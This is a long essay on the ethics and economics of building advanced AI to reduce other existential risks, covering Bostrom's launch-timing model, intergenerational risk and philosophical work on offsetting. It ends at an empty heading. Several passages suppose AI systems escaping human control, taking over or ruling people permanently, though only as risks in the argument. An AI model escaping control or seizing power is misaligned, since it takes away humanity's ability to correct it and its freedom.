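Good policy could make faster technological development safe. A city can monitor its sewage for new pathogens from several risky experiments at the same cost as from one. But every laboratory needs its own safety equipment, so that cost grows with the number of experiments. In their 2024 model, Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that all protection works like sewage monitoring, and they accept that this exaggerates how much policy can help.

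AI involves both kinds of risk. Gan counts the danger of running an existing model as a state risk. Training a stronger model adds a transition risk that depends on how much more capable the new model is, regardless of how quickly developers build it. On these assumptions, slowing down without doing extra safety research increases the total risk, because people live with dangerous models for longer and still face the same transition risks.

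However, there is good reason to think the pace of AI development matters too. Engineers learn what is wrong with one system by studying it before they build the next. If AI systems take over AI research, several generations of systems could appear before anyone has understood the first. AI would then resemble the example in which speed is disproportionately dangerous, and what holds for growth in general would be a poor guide to how fast to build AI. Nobody has measured how strongly the danger depends on speed, so we can't use the model to find the safest pace.

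There may also be no single moment when the danger from AI ends. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers AI risk that accumulates gradually as well as risk from one decisive event. If AI systems could escape human control in any year after a successful launch, that danger counts toward *d*₁ and limits how far AI can lower it.

### The time of perils

People who hope for lasting safety usually assume that humanity is living through a "time of perils", a period of high existential risk after which the risk will fall to a very low level and stay there. The astronomer Carl Sagan imagined many planets going through such a period. Some civilisations learn to limit what they do with their technology and reach safety, while others destroy themselves.

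The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this idea in *High risk, low reward*. His main target is the view that reducing existential risk has astronomical value, but his calculations also show how much the value of the future depends on reaching a very low risk. If every century has a 20% chance of extinction, the future's expected value is only four times that of the present century. Cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century adds five-ninths of a century's value. Even a 90% cut, to 2% per century, adds only 45 centuries' worth. The future would be astronomically valuable only if the risk fell close to zero and stayed there.

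The EA Forum entry *time of perils* lists several of researcher Carl Shulman's reasons for optimism. He expects space settlement to protect civilisation from local disasters, and aligned AI to block threats from misaligned AI. He also thinks advanced technology would make policies much more stable, so AI police could enforce a ban on wars with weapons of mass destruction for billions of years. He suggests that wealth could protect people against all natural disasters, and that cheap detectors and sterilisation could be everywhere.

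Harris (2023), in *Summary*, written for the Global Priorities Institute, sets out three arguments for the time of perils that Thorstad considers. One is that humanity will grow wiser. Thorstad doubts that better coordination would be enough, since some countries already contain 15% of the world's population and could presumably cause a catastrophe alone. He also doubts that governments will become much more patient than their voters.

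Thorstad thinks the Kuznets curve is the best of the three arguments, but he criticises Aschenbrenner's 2020 version for assuming that risk comes from consumption. The risk of bioterrorism, for example, grows with people's ability to make pathogens, whether or not they consume more. Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their later model, in which risk depends directly on technology, avoids this criticism. That model doesn't resolve Thorstad's other worries, that money may not be enough to control the risks and that real governments may not choose the best policy.

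Space settlement would protect humanity from an asteroid hitting Earth. Thorstad doubts it would help much against bioterrorism or misaligned AI, which he considers more worrying. He seems right about AI in particular, because a hostile system that could build spacecraft could follow people wherever they settled. Very distant settlements might be safer, but humanity has to survive long enough to build them.

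The arguments that growth or space settlement would end the time of perils can also weaken the case for building advanced AI as protection, because a large AI risk is much harder to justify if that period would end without it.

### Could superintelligence end it?

Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might put civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage existential risks, but he leaves this possibility out, saying the question is too difficult for one paper. Larks, a commenter on Harris's summary, called this omission very unsatisfactory, because AGI is the main reason most people believe in the time of perils. Jeremy Gillen, another commenter, wrote that aligned AGI should reduce other existential risks permanently. The commenter titotal replied that expecting AI to bring every risk almost to zero for the rest of time "seems like wishful thinking". An AI that halved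 the risk from 20% to 10% per century would raise the expected value of the future only from four centuries to nine.

Wei Dai, also commenting on Harris, asked what could keep the risk at 10% per century forever. Once a civilisation had discovered nearly every technology, new inventions would no longer surprise it, and it could build defences against all known dangers. The risk would then stay high only if there were some threat that nobody could defend against, or could afford to. He put the chance that such a threat exists at perhaps 20%.

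Wei Dai's argument is a good reply to the assumption that risk must stay high. It is a weaker reason to expect safety soon after superintelligence arrives, because the system would first have to find the remaining technologies, and finding them could be dangerous. The argument also concerns only what a civilisation could build. The civilisation's members might still disagree about who should control the defences, or fight to stop anyone from building them.

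### What a lasting guard would require

To have a 90% chance of surviving a million years, humanity would need an average risk of catastrophe of about 1 in 10 million a year, which is 10,000 times lower than 0.1% a year. Even a risk that keeps falling may not fall fast enough. If it is 10% this century, 5% in the next, 3.3% in the one after and so on, catastrophe is still certain eventually. If it starts at 10% and halves every century instead, humanity has about an 81% chance of surviving forever.

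An AI guard that achieved this would have to know about every laboratory and computer that could produce a catastrophe, including those in space. It would need enough power to stop any government or rival AI, and enough foresight to recognise dangers not yet invented. It would also have to keep its goals through every repair and upgrade, and resist every attempt to take it over. If someone had even a 0.01% chance each year of capturing it and using it to ruin humanity's future, the total annual risk could never fall below 0.01%.

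AI police that could enforce a weapons treaty for billions of years would also be an effective tool for oppression, because they could enforce a ban on criticising the government for just as long. They could keep people in what Ord calls a "world in chains", which *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, please!, describes as relying on surveillance and indoctrination.

An off switch for the guard would reduce this danger, but terrorists or a future dictator might use it too. If nobody could switch the guard off, any mistake in its original instructions could be permanent. The risk that its builders create a tyranny at launch belongs in *a*, along with the risk of extinction.

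A guard with narrower powers might be a reasonable compromise. For example, it could inspect DNA synthesisers and large data centres but have no access to private conversations, and it could need the agreement of several countries before using force. It would miss some dangers, so the hazard would fall less. If it cut the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 0.05%, building AI would lengthen average survival only if the AI risk were below 50%, rather than below 90%, even if the guard lasted for ever.

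## Who bears the AI risk, and who receives the protection?

The danger of launching advanced AI comes at the start and falls on everyone alive at the time. The protection builds up slowly, and if it lasts for centuries, most of it goes to people who haven't been born yet. An AI system could therefore make humanity much safer over a thousand years while making many people alive today less safe.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that launching AI now carries a 5% risk of immediate catastrophe, and that success cuts the yearly hazard from 0.1% to 0.01%. Humanity's chance of surviving for *t* years is then e^(−0.001*t*) without AI and 0.95 × e^(−0.0001*t*) with it. The cumulative risk is higher with AI for about the first 57 years and lower after that.

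| Years a person has left at launch | Risk of living through or dying in a catastrophe without AI | The same risk with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3.9% | 5.4% |
| 80 | 7.7% | 5.8% |

Someone with 40 years left to live would take on 5 percentage points of AI risk and get about 3.5 points of protection from other risks. Someone with 80 years left would take on the same AI risk and get about 7 points of protection. The average person alive today has roughly 40 years left, so most people would take on more risk than they would be protected from. Whether they could reasonably object is a separate question.

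The break-even point depends heavily on the AI risk. If the risk is 1%, break-even comes after 11 years, and almost everyone gains. If it is 10%, as Ord estimates, break-even comes after 117 years, so practically nobody alive at the launch would gain any safety.

### People born after the launch

A woman born a century after the launch who lives for 80 years has about a 0.8% risk of an existential catastrophe during her life, compared with 7.7% for someone born at the same time in a world without AI. She never faces the 5% risk of AI causing extinction herself, because she would not exist if it had.

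The fact that everyone born after the launch benefits from it doesn't show that the launch was a good idea, because people are born later only if humanity survives. They would all benefit even if AI had a 99% chance of causing extinction.

It isn't even clear that AI made the woman safer. Launching superintelligence would change where people work, whom they meet and when they have children. A child conceived a month later comes from a different egg and sperm, so after a few generations almost everyone alive would be someone who wouldn't otherwise have existed. This raises the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). An act can seem to harm or benefit future people who would never have existed without it.

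The woman in the example probably owes her existence to the launch. Without it, she wouldn't have faced a 7.7% risk, because someone else would have lived instead. One premise of the argument for AI is that an act doesn't wrong people if it lowers their total risk, but the launch didn't lower hers. The launch could lower the risk to people who were already alive, but many of them face a higher risk in the example.

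An advocate could reply that whoever is alive in the next century will be safer if AI succeeds. Governments reason this way when they build flood defences for towns whose future residents nobody can name, and the reasoning seems good. But the reply compares two different groups of people, those who would exist if AI were launched and those who would exist if it were not. Someone who thinks that each individual must be able to accept a risk imposed on her will still ask which individual the launch made safer.

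### Can anyone complain about never existing?

Most people think that a couple who decide against having children don't wrong the children they would have had, because there is nobody to wrong. Some people also think that losing every future generation would be the worst part of extinction. These views are compatible, because an outcome can be terrible even if the people who never exist as a result aren't wronged.

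An advocate of AI has to take the same view of whether never existing is a loss when counting AI's benefits and its risks. If she credits AI with preventing a pandemic that would have stopped future people from existing, she also has to count the chance that AI itself stops them from existing. In the example, AI still raises the chance that humanity survives for 200 years from about 82% to 93%. But if never existing is no loss to anyone, AI doesn't benefit future people by making sure they exist. It can then protect them only from catastrophes that happen during their lives or leave them a ruined world.

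### When people survive an AI catastrophe

If AI permanently takes control without killing everyone, people born later do bear the AI risk. Suppose the 5% risk in the example is a risk of permanent AI rule, and people would keep having children under it. Suppose also that every other catastrophe would cause extinction. A woman born a century later then has about a 5% chance of spending her whole life under AI rule. Her total risk, including the remaining danger from other catastrophes, is about 5.8%, compared with 7.7% without AI.

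She is still slightly safer, but she would be less safe if the AI risk were above about 7%. The total also combines very different harms. Without AI, she might die in a catastrophe after 50 good years, whereas under AI rule, she and her children might never control their own lives.

The protection is also larger if the other catastrophes would leave survivors. If a war or pandemic would leave all later generations living as foragers, AI helps a future person by preventing those disasters both before her birth and during her life. The chance that she is born into a ruined world or sees it ruined during her life then falls from about 16% to 7%.

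Even someone living under AI rule might owe her existence to the launch, so the non-identity problem still arises. If she does, and her life is worth living, she can't say that the builders made her worse off. But the philosopher Gregory Kavka imagined a couple who conceive a child in order to sell her into slavery. It's very hard to believe that they don't wrong the child, even if her life is worth living and she would never have existed otherwise. One explanation is that people can wrong someone by leaving her without basic freedoms, even if their act doesn't make her worse off. If so, people living under AI rule have a complaint that people who never exist can't have.

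### Bostrom's case for people alive today

In his 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence, Bostrom avoids these difficulties by considering only the interests of people who already exist. His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that people would live another 40 years on average without it, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth (73 years) and the median age (just over 30). He assumes that with it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at about 0.07%, the same as for a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years.

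If *x* is the chance that AI immediately kills everyone, launching increases life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

This holds as long as *x* is below about 97.1%. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33.3%.

Bostrom then considers waiting while researchers make AI safer. His rule has almost the same form as the one in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, but it uses an individual's yearly risk of death instead of the yearly risk to humanity. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, the individual risk is 2.5% a year. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, people should launch when it reaches about 19%. They should launch at once if it starts at 5%, wait eight months if it starts at 20%, and wait about nine years if it starts at 50%.

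He adds several complications, which change the last of these waits as follows:

| Assumptions, with AI risk starting at 50% and falling by 10% a year | Best wait |
|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years |
| Each year counts 3% less than the year before | 11.3 years |
| The same, and life after launch is twice as good | 6.7 years |
| The same, and extra years matter less to people who already expect a long life | 8.4 years |

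With all these assumptions, people would launch while AI still had about a 21% chance of killing everyone. Bostrom also considers a case where AGI is five years away, AI risk starts at 20%, and safety research goes fastest once AGI exists. If people could reach AGI immediately, the best plan would be to do so and then pause for about 1.3 years before launching.

### The old, the sick and the poor

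The best launch date differs from person to person. If AI risk falls by 10% a year, then under Bostrom's rule someone with ten years left should accept a launch at a risk of about 48%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until the risk is about 13%. Sick people and poor people tend to die sooner, so they have less time to wait for safer AI. Poor people also have less to lose, and more to gain if AI brings great wealth. A government that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore launch earlier.

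People also care about each other, so a grandmother might prefer a later launch for her grandchildren's sake, while they might prefer an earlier one for hers. Bostrom thinks these concerns may roughly cancel out. He also considers the view that living well past 70 adds little value, which would favour waiting because the young would risk losing a normal lifespan and the old would have less to gain. He rejects this view because illness and loneliness are the main reasons old age seems unattractive now, and superintelligence might cure them.

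In the break-even example, by contrast, the people with the fewest years left lost. They die too soon to benefit much from protection against future catastrophes, but they have the most to gain from a cure for ageing. An advocate who says that AI would protect future generations and save the dying is describing benefits to different people, who may want AI launched at different times.

### Why the argument for speed doesn't carry over to posterity

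Nearly all of the 97% limit comes from curing ageing and disease. Suppose superintelligence cut the yearly existential risk from 0.1% to 0.01% but left the risk of death from other causes unchanged. In Bostrom's model, a person's yearly risk of death would fall from 2.5% to 2.41%, and the highest acceptable AI risk would be about 3.6%, so even the 5% risk in the break-even example would be too high.

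Deaths from ageing also explain why the waits are so short. The table compares Bostrom's waits with those that would maximise humanity's chance of survival if the background risk were 0.1% a year and a successful launch ended it. The figures in the last column come from applying the same rule to that smaller risk.

| AI risk at the start, falling by 10% a year | Best wait for people alive now | Best wait for humanity's survival |
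|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 16 years |
| 20% | 8 months | 29 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 38 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 42 years |

If the cure for ageing arrives in 2080 instead of 2030, people who die in between miss it. People born in 2300 lose very little, because they get it either way. For later generations, the delay matters mainly through its effect on existential risk.

Some of Bostrom's results support this. In one version of his model, AGI is available immediately and starts with a 50% risk. If ordinary death rates suddenly fell to the level he expects after a successful launch, the best pause would grow from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 if people discounted the future half as much. He also writes that if we became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to launch in 50 years. So better medicine, perhaps developed with narrow AI,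 would make waiting more attractive even to people who care only about those alive today.

The model probably overstates the case for speed even for people alive today. It assumes that they die at a constant rate of 2.5% a year, but the world's actual death rate is only about 0.75% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day, because most people are still fairly young. The harm from a short delay depends on how many people die during it. With a yearly death rate of 0.75%, people following the same rule would launch when AI risk fell to about 6%, instead of 19%. If the risk started at 20%, that would mean waiting roughly a decade, instead of eight months.

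More than a billion people would also be born during a ten-year wait. Bostrom leaves them out of his calculation because they don't exist yet, although they would be children at launch and have almost their whole lives to lose.

### Critics and replies

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Haggstrom finds it striking that Bostrom left out future generations, since Bostrom's earlier work did so much to persuade people that those generations matter. Haggstrom also criticises Bostrom for ignoring what people want apart from their own well-being, and for never mentioning consent. Haggstrom thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

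Bostrom says clearly that he is considering only existing people and that his results don't support any particular policy by themselves. Haggstrom calls this a "deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless conclusion after giving others the arguments for it. That seems too harsh, since philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't hold. But Bostrom also states some conclusions without the restriction, such as his claim that superintelligence is best compared to surgery for a fatal condition. A reader could easily forget that he has left out future people.

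A commenter on the online version of the paper made a similar complaint, and added that existing people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that he wouldn't argue that his approach was the correct one, but thought it might be part of a more plausible view and so worth studying separately. He agreed that people may want the world not to end, but said this belonged in an analysis of existential risk, which he had left for possible future work.

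Another commenter asked what would have happened if earlier generations had reasoned the same way. Suppose people in 1500 had 30 years left on average and had found a machine with a 90% chance of killing everyone and a 10% chance of letting them live for 1,400 years. Using it would have more than quadrupled their life expectancy, but almost certainly none of us would have been born. This is a strong reason not to let one generation's interests settle the matter, though it doesn't show that those interests count for nothing. People dying today might reasonably ask how much they should give up for people who may never exist.

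Some participants in the discussion doubted that most people care much about the distant future. One pointed to falling birth rates and rising carbon emissions, and to a survey by Schubert and colleagues in which people didn't consider human extinction uniquely bad when asked directly. But people can care about the future without having more children or paying much more for energy. Even a modest concern for later generations could change the best launch date, because the model assumes no concern for them.

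Haggstrom guesses that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once. Bostrom's later models allow for this reluctance, using an estimate from health economics of how strong it is. If we ignore discounting, someone that cautious would still accept about a 93% risk of death for the chance to live 1,400 years instead of 40. Studies of how people value ordinary lifespans are weak evidence that anyone would accept such a gamble.

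The models also treat an AI catastrophe as immediate death. Bostrom notes that a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone, and infers that people could accept an even higher risk of building one. But that follows only if the survivors' lives would be worth living. If AI kept them alive in terrible conditions, the acceptable risk would be lower than the models imply.

Some writers think Bostrom's older work was the mistake. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* disputes the idea that AI's link to extinction makes AI policy different from policy on housing, medicine and even war, and traces that idea to his essay *Astronomical Waste* (2003). Bostrom found there that even a very long delay can be worthwhile if it lowers existential risk, provided all possible future people count. His 2003 and 2026 results don't contradict each other, because he considered different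 groups of people in each.

### What safety is worth to people alive today

People who care only about those alive today can still have good reason to spend money on AI safety. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that US agencies value a life at about $10 million. At that rate, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person. His main example assumes a one-off 1% risk of extinction after ten years, half of which spending could remove. Even without counting future generations, the best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1%, although it was zero in about a third of them, usually because the risk was tiny or money did little to reduce it. In an earlier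 model, Jones had found, much as Bostrom did, that people might accept fairly large risks from AI if it also lowered death rates. The two results are compatible because a person who expects AI to give her a much longer life has more reason both to want it and to pay to make it safe. Bostrom takes the pace of safety research as given, but spending on this scale might speed it up, which could make AI safer without a longer wait. When Jones also counts one future generation as large as today's population, the best level of spending in his main example rises from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP.

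## Does removing one risk cancel the wrong of imposing another?

If successful AI would remove more risk than building it adds, its builders could defend themselves the way many air travellers do when they pay for trees to absorb the carbon dioxide from their flights. This defence, called offsetting, pairs an act that adds risk with one that removes as much, and claims that the pair is permissible. *Carbon Offsetting* (2022) uses "moral equivalence" to mean that emitting and offsetting is morally the same as not emitting. If that were true, an average American could emit more than 14 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year without guilt by paying $210 for offsets. The paper rejects the idea, and other philosophers have found cases where adding and removing equal amounts of danger seems plainly wrong.

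### Three boat trips

Barry and Cullity (2021) ask when someone can make a risky act permissible by pairing it with an act that reduces risk. They argue from cases about a river, which Berkey restates with numbers in *When is it Permissible to Impose and Offset Risks?* In one case, a man goes boating, and his boat releases 100 units of a toxin. By itself, this would cause one extra cancer death on average in the town downstream. But he also runs an extractor that removes 100 units from the river, so the townspeople are in no more danger than if he had stayed at home. Barry and Cullity think his trip is permissible.

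Now suppose the townspeople had already paid him to extract 100 units. He extracts them and then goes boating, which puts 100 units back. The river is no more toxic than before, but the townspeople paid for a cleaner one. He can't excuse his trip with an extraction he already owed them.

In another version, his neighbour Ned is about to go boating, which would release 100 units. The man pays Ned to stay home and then goes boating himself. The river again contains as much toxin as it would have otherwise, but he seems to have replaced Ned's wrong with his own.

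Barry and Cullity conclude that we need several baselines. A baseline is the situation we compare an act with when we say that it raises or lowers someone's risk.

| Baseline | The risk people would face if... | The case behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | the man did neither thing | He boats and extracts |
| Moralized | he did only what he already owed them | He boats after a paid extraction |
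| Attributional | neither he nor the person he stopped did anything risky | He boats after paying Ned to stay at home |

A set of acts must not impose excessive risk relative to any of these baselines, or to a fourth that combines them. Even then, Barry and Cullity would say only that the risk doesn't make the acts wrong. The acts could still be wrong for some other reason.

### The baselines applied to AI

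In an earlier example, the chance of existential catastrophe was 20% without advanced AI and 14.5% with it. AI added a 10% risk of its own, but if it succeeded, the other risks fell from 20% to 5%. Suppose that 1 of those 15 percentage points came from asteroids and natural pandemics, and the other 14 from wars and engineered pandemics that other people would have started. Suppose also that a government is building the AI, and that it could have removed 6 of those 14 points without AI and had a duty to do so.

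| Baseline | Risk at the baseline | Risk with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 20% | 14.5% | Down 5.5 points |
| Moralized | 14% | 14.5% | Up 0.5 points |
| Attributional | 6% | 14.5% | Up 8.5 points |

Someone who compares AI only with the standard baseline will conclude that the project makes people safer, even though it more than doubles their risk against the attributional baseline. The example also overstates AI's likely benefit, because Ord puts the natural risk at only about 0.01% per century. By his estimates, an AI project that removed all natural risk would offset about a thousandth of AI's own 10% risk.

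The builders might also get credit if AI removed carbon dioxide that people had already put into the air, because it would then resemble the extractor, which removes toxin that other boaters have already released. But climate change is a very small part of the existential risk Ord estimates. Nearly all the protection advocates hope for would come from stopping wars and engineered pandemics, for which the builders may get no credit.

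### Stopping an attack and surviving one

How much credit the builders get depends on how AI would provide the protection. Barry and Cullity distinguish sequestering, which removes a dangerous substance already in the environment, from forestalling, which stops someone else from releasing it. If a terrorist has released a virus, an AI system that designs a vaccine works much like the extractor. But if AI spots the terrorist's DNA order and the police arrest him, the builders are like the man who paid Ned to stay at home. They could get credit for an AI system that shoots down missiles in flight, but not for one that talks a president out of launching them.

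Nuclear arsenals are harder to classify. Dismantling a warhead resembles taking toxin out of the river, because the warhead already exists. But it also prevents a future launch, without which the warhead might never have hurt anyone.

This distinction is awkward for advocates of AI, because the best protection from pandemics is to stop people from making the pathogens, and the builders get no credit for that under the attributional baseline. It is also awkward for Barry and Cullity. The people at risk would much rather not be attacked than get a vaccine afterwards, so it is strange to count only the vaccine in the project's favour.

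*Who's Responsible for Offset Harms?* (2020), a blog post, discusses a puzzle by the philosopher Caspar Hare in which a woman pays her neighbour not to dump a barrel of toxic waste in a river and then dumps her own, which ruins a farm. The post's author thinks the neighbour, rather than the woman, is responsible for the damage. The equivalent claim about AI is much harder to believe. If AI stopped a terrorist from releasing a virus and later killed everyone, the claim would imply that the terrorist was responsible for a catastrophe he had no part in.

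### What governments already owe their people

The moralized baseline matters most when a government builds the AI or pays for it. People pay taxes partly for protection from disease and war, much as the townspeople paid for the extraction. A government that neglected its pandemic defences for years can't fairly claim credit when AI does that work. Its AI project has to make people safer than they would have been if the government had done its job.

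But a government can't owe its people something impossible. If only superintelligence could stop some kinds of pandemic, the government has no prior duty to stop them by other means, and it can count that protection in AI's favour. It probably does owe people cheaper measures already available, such as DNA screening and a stock of respirators. So the moralized baseline removes some of AI's credit for pandemic protection, and more as ordinary defences improve.

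Hill, in *No Special Morality for Carbon Emitting*, thinks people can owe this kind of protection even if nobody has paid them for it. He imagines a gun with a switch that dissolves bullets other people have fired. Curious about how the gun works, you fire it recklessly into a crowd, leaving the switch on just long enough to save one person for each person you kill. The expected number of deaths is the same as if you had done nothing, but you have clearly acted wrongly.

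Hill uses this case to argue that Barry and Cullity can't defend even the man who boats and extracts. If flipping the switch is so easy that you owed it to the crowd anyway, then the boater, who also only has to flip a switch, owed the town his extraction and can't use it to excuse his trip. If neither you nor the boater owed anything, the shooting passes the test too.

If Hill is right, private companies can also owe people protection when providing it requires very little of them. An AI company then couldn't take credit for safeguards it could easily have provided without building anything dangerous. But few protections against existential risk are as easy as flipping a switch, so his argument probably removes less of the AI company's credit than of the boater's.

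The moralized baseline has a strange consequence when the danger crosses borders. A government owes more pandemic defence to its own citizens than to foreigners, but an AI catastrophe could kill both. Because the government owes foreigners less, it can claim more credit for protecting them from pandemics, so it could find it easier to justify endangering them than its own citizens. Future people, like foreigners, have paid the government no taxes, and it would be odd if that made it easier to justify endangering them.

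### Berkey's objection

Berkey accepts the standard and moralized baselines but objects to the attributional one. In his main case, the river already contains 1,000 units of toxin, and both the man and Ned plan to go boating. The man could spend $100 to extract 100 units, or he could pay Ned $50 to stay home. Either way, the river would end up with 1,100 units. If he instead paid Ned $50 and spent another $50 to extract 50 units, it would end up with only 1,050.

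The townspeople would prefer the last option. But on Barry and Cullity's view, the man is permitted to extract 100 units and not permitted to choose the combination, because the combination adds 50 units to the river relative to the attributional baseline, which gives him no credit for stopping Ned. Berkey finds it implausible that the man may choose the more dangerous plan but not the safer one, especially since the two are equally burdensome to him.

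Berkey instead proposes that the man must spend at least as much as it would cost to offset his whole trip by extraction, in whatever way makes the townspeople safest. He may pay Ned to stay at home, but he can't use Ned's bad intentions to get a cheaper offset. If extractors don't exist, he may not go boating at all, because his only excuse would be Ned's plan to do something wrong.

Builders of AI seem to be in much the same position as a boater without an extractor. Natural risks are too small to offset a 10% risk of catastrophe, so most of the builders' case depends on dangers that other people would create. If the AI risk were below 1 in 10,000, they could in principle offset it by removing natural risks alone. Berkey's rule would then let them spend the same money on preventing a war instead, if that made people safer.

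Carbon offsets are cheap partly because most people don't buy them, which leaves plenty of inexpensive ways to absorb carbon. He argues that if failing to offset is wrong, people who offset luxury emissions should spend as much as offsetting would cost if everyone else did it too. Similar reasoning applies to AI, since background risk is high partly because governments have neglected arms control and pandemic defence. The builders would have to show that AI was worth its risk even if governments had done better.

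But people don't live in that world. A woman who may die in a nuclear war is in just as much danger even if the war would be someone else's fault, and she might want AI to prevent it.

Berkey partly allows for this. He objects to the boater because the trip benefits only the boater and his passengers. He accepts that other people's bad intentions can sometimes justify acts that would otherwise be wrong, as when a bystander injures an attacker to save his victim. The victim's interests justify the injury, and AI builders could likewise appeal to the interests of the people they hope to protect. Berkey also notes that Barry and Cullity suggest in one passage that forestalling might be justified if it is necessary to reduce people's overall risk, though he thinks the rest of their article rules this out.

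### Endangering one group and protecting another

The philosopher Orri Stefánsson objects even to offsetting emissions by extracting carbon from the atmosphere. He argues that a person's emissions may harm some people while her offsets help others, often at a different time and place. Since we owe duties of justice to specific people, he thinks, helping someone else doesn't fulfill her duty to those she harms.

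Barry and Cullity, in *Do we impose undue risk when we emit and offset?*, reply that you can change who suffers harm without making anyone's prospects worse. They imagine a lottery where someone draws a ball from a bag to decide which person will be harmed. If you shake the bag just before the draw, you will probably change who is harmed, but you won't make anyone more likely to be chosen. They think emitting and offsetting can also change who is harmed without raising anyone's risk, as long as people buy enough offsets at the right times.

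Barry and Cullity contrast two boaters. Meg puts toxin in a river and removes the same amount from it, so everyone downstream faces the same risk as before. Greg puts toxin in one river and removes it from another. This makes one town safer and another more dangerous, and it isn't clear how he could justify this to the town he endangers. They agree with Stefánsson about people like Greg, but deny that everyone who offsets is like him.

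AI builders are like Greg in one important way, because AI adds risk at the start and removes it later. In the break-even example, launching AI raised the risk to someone with 40 years left and lowered it for someone with 80. The builders can't tell the older person that they merely shook the bag, because everyone knew in advance that people her age would be worse off.

Even the younger person may have a complaint. Barry and Cullity say that a person's prospects depend on both the probability of each possible outcome and how much harm it would do. If she would otherwise live exactly 80 more years, an AI catastrophe at launch would take all of them, while a later catastrophe would take fewer. So if AI brings no medical benefits, launching it shortens her life by about 1.2 years on average, even though it makes her less likely to die in a catastrophe. The person with 40 years left loses about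 1.3 years on average.

Carbon offsets also involve delays, because they usually take effect after the emissions do. Barry and Cullity admit this, but they calculate that the harm is tiny. They start from the philosopher John Broome's estimate that one person's lifetime emissions, without offsets, shorten other people's lives by about six months in total. If each offset takes effect a year late, they estimate that this falls to about four hours. In the AI example, each person loses more than a year because of the delay, so the builders can't dismiss the harm as tiny.

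### Could someone offset anything?

John, Askell and Wilkinson, in *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, agree with Stefánsson that standard carbon offsets don't undo the harm done by emissions. Small changes in the atmosphere grow until they alter storms and floods decades later, so a flight will harm different people from those a new forest helps. They compare someone who offsets a flight to an arsonist who burns down a house with a family of six inside, then pays for fire safety improvements that save at least as many people elsewhere. The arsonist clearly acts wrongly, however much he donates.

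John and colleagues argue that we face a dilemma if we say that a flight can be offset but Marvin's crime is too serious to be. Suppose that a person can offset one minor wrong by helping people other than those she harms. We can then imagine a long series of acts from that wrong to Marvin's, each only slightly worse than the one before. If a slightly larger donation can always offset a slightly worse act, then some donation can offset burning a family to death. To avoid this conclusion, we have to say that at some point in the series, an act can be offset but a very slightly worse one can't be, no matter how much good the person does.

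John and colleagues think both options are less plausible than the view that this kind of offsetting never works. Their proof also assumes that wrongs can be consistently ordered by seriousness, and that seriousness increases without large gaps. Someone could deny the second assumption by saying that murder, for example, is in a category of its own. They reply that people can also act with any probability of committing murder, from almost zero to certainty, and that the wrongs of taking these risks fill the gap.

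Their argument is weaker if the boundary is vague. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it being a heap, but that doesn't show that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, people may be able to offset some wrongs but not others, with unclear cases in between. This reply probably wouldn't help AI builders much, since a 10% chance of killing everyone is hardly a borderline case. It would help them more if the chance were one in a billion.

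John and colleagues also deny that an act is permissible just because it leaves everyone's prospects unchanged. In their example, a mercenary fires bullets into the air so that they will fall on a crowd of civilians. Before the bullets land, she regrets it and throws her bulletproof vest into the crowd, which reduces each person's risk by as much as the bullets raised it. She still seems to act wrongly. But the mercenary fired to kill people, and AI builders would have no such aim, so her case is weak evidence that they act wrongly too.

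### An existing danger or a new one

Deigan (2021) may have a better explanation of why some offsets work. *Offsetting Harm* describes a machine that is about to give someone a painful electric shock, and the more weight there is on a scale, the stronger the shock will be. If you put one weight on the scale and take an equal one off, she has no complaint against you. But if you stop the machine and then give her an identical shock yourself, you wrong her. Deigan concludes that people can offset their contribution to a particular harm, but can't offset inflicting one harm by preventing another.

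Byrne, in *Increasing the Risk That Someone Will Die*, reaches a similar view by distinguishing the risk that someone dies from the risk that you kill him. Suppose a gunman is about to play Russian roulette with Ben, using an eight-chamber revolver holding four bullets. Annie swaps the revolver for a six-chamber one but also steals a bullet, so Ben's chance of dying is still one in two. Byrne thinks she doesn't wrong Ben even if the gunman then shoots him. By contrast, suppose Annie fires a bullet into the air and stops someone else from firing one. If her bullet lands on Ben and kills him, she has wronged him, although she didn't raise his overall chance of dying.

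On both views, the builders might be able to offset some of the dangers of AI. If their system made it easier for terrorists to design a virus but also helped doctors stop the same virus, they would have raised and lowered the same risk. An AI takeover is different, because nobody would face it if nobody built advanced AI. Byrne suspects that people who create the particular danger that someone dies from kill him, instead of merely making his death more likely. If so, the builders would be killing anyone who died in a takeover, and they couldn't offset that by preventing a nuclear war.

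This fits the common belief that a doctor who has saved several lives may not then kill a patient. But it's less clear why the origin of a danger should matter so much to the person who faces it. Deigan admits that it is hard to explain why it is wrong to replace one harm with an identical one, but not wrong to add and subtract equal amounts of the same harm. A future person choosing between a 20% risk of nuclear war and a 10% risk of an AI takeover might not care that someone created the second risk deliberately.

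### How building AI differs from a boat trip

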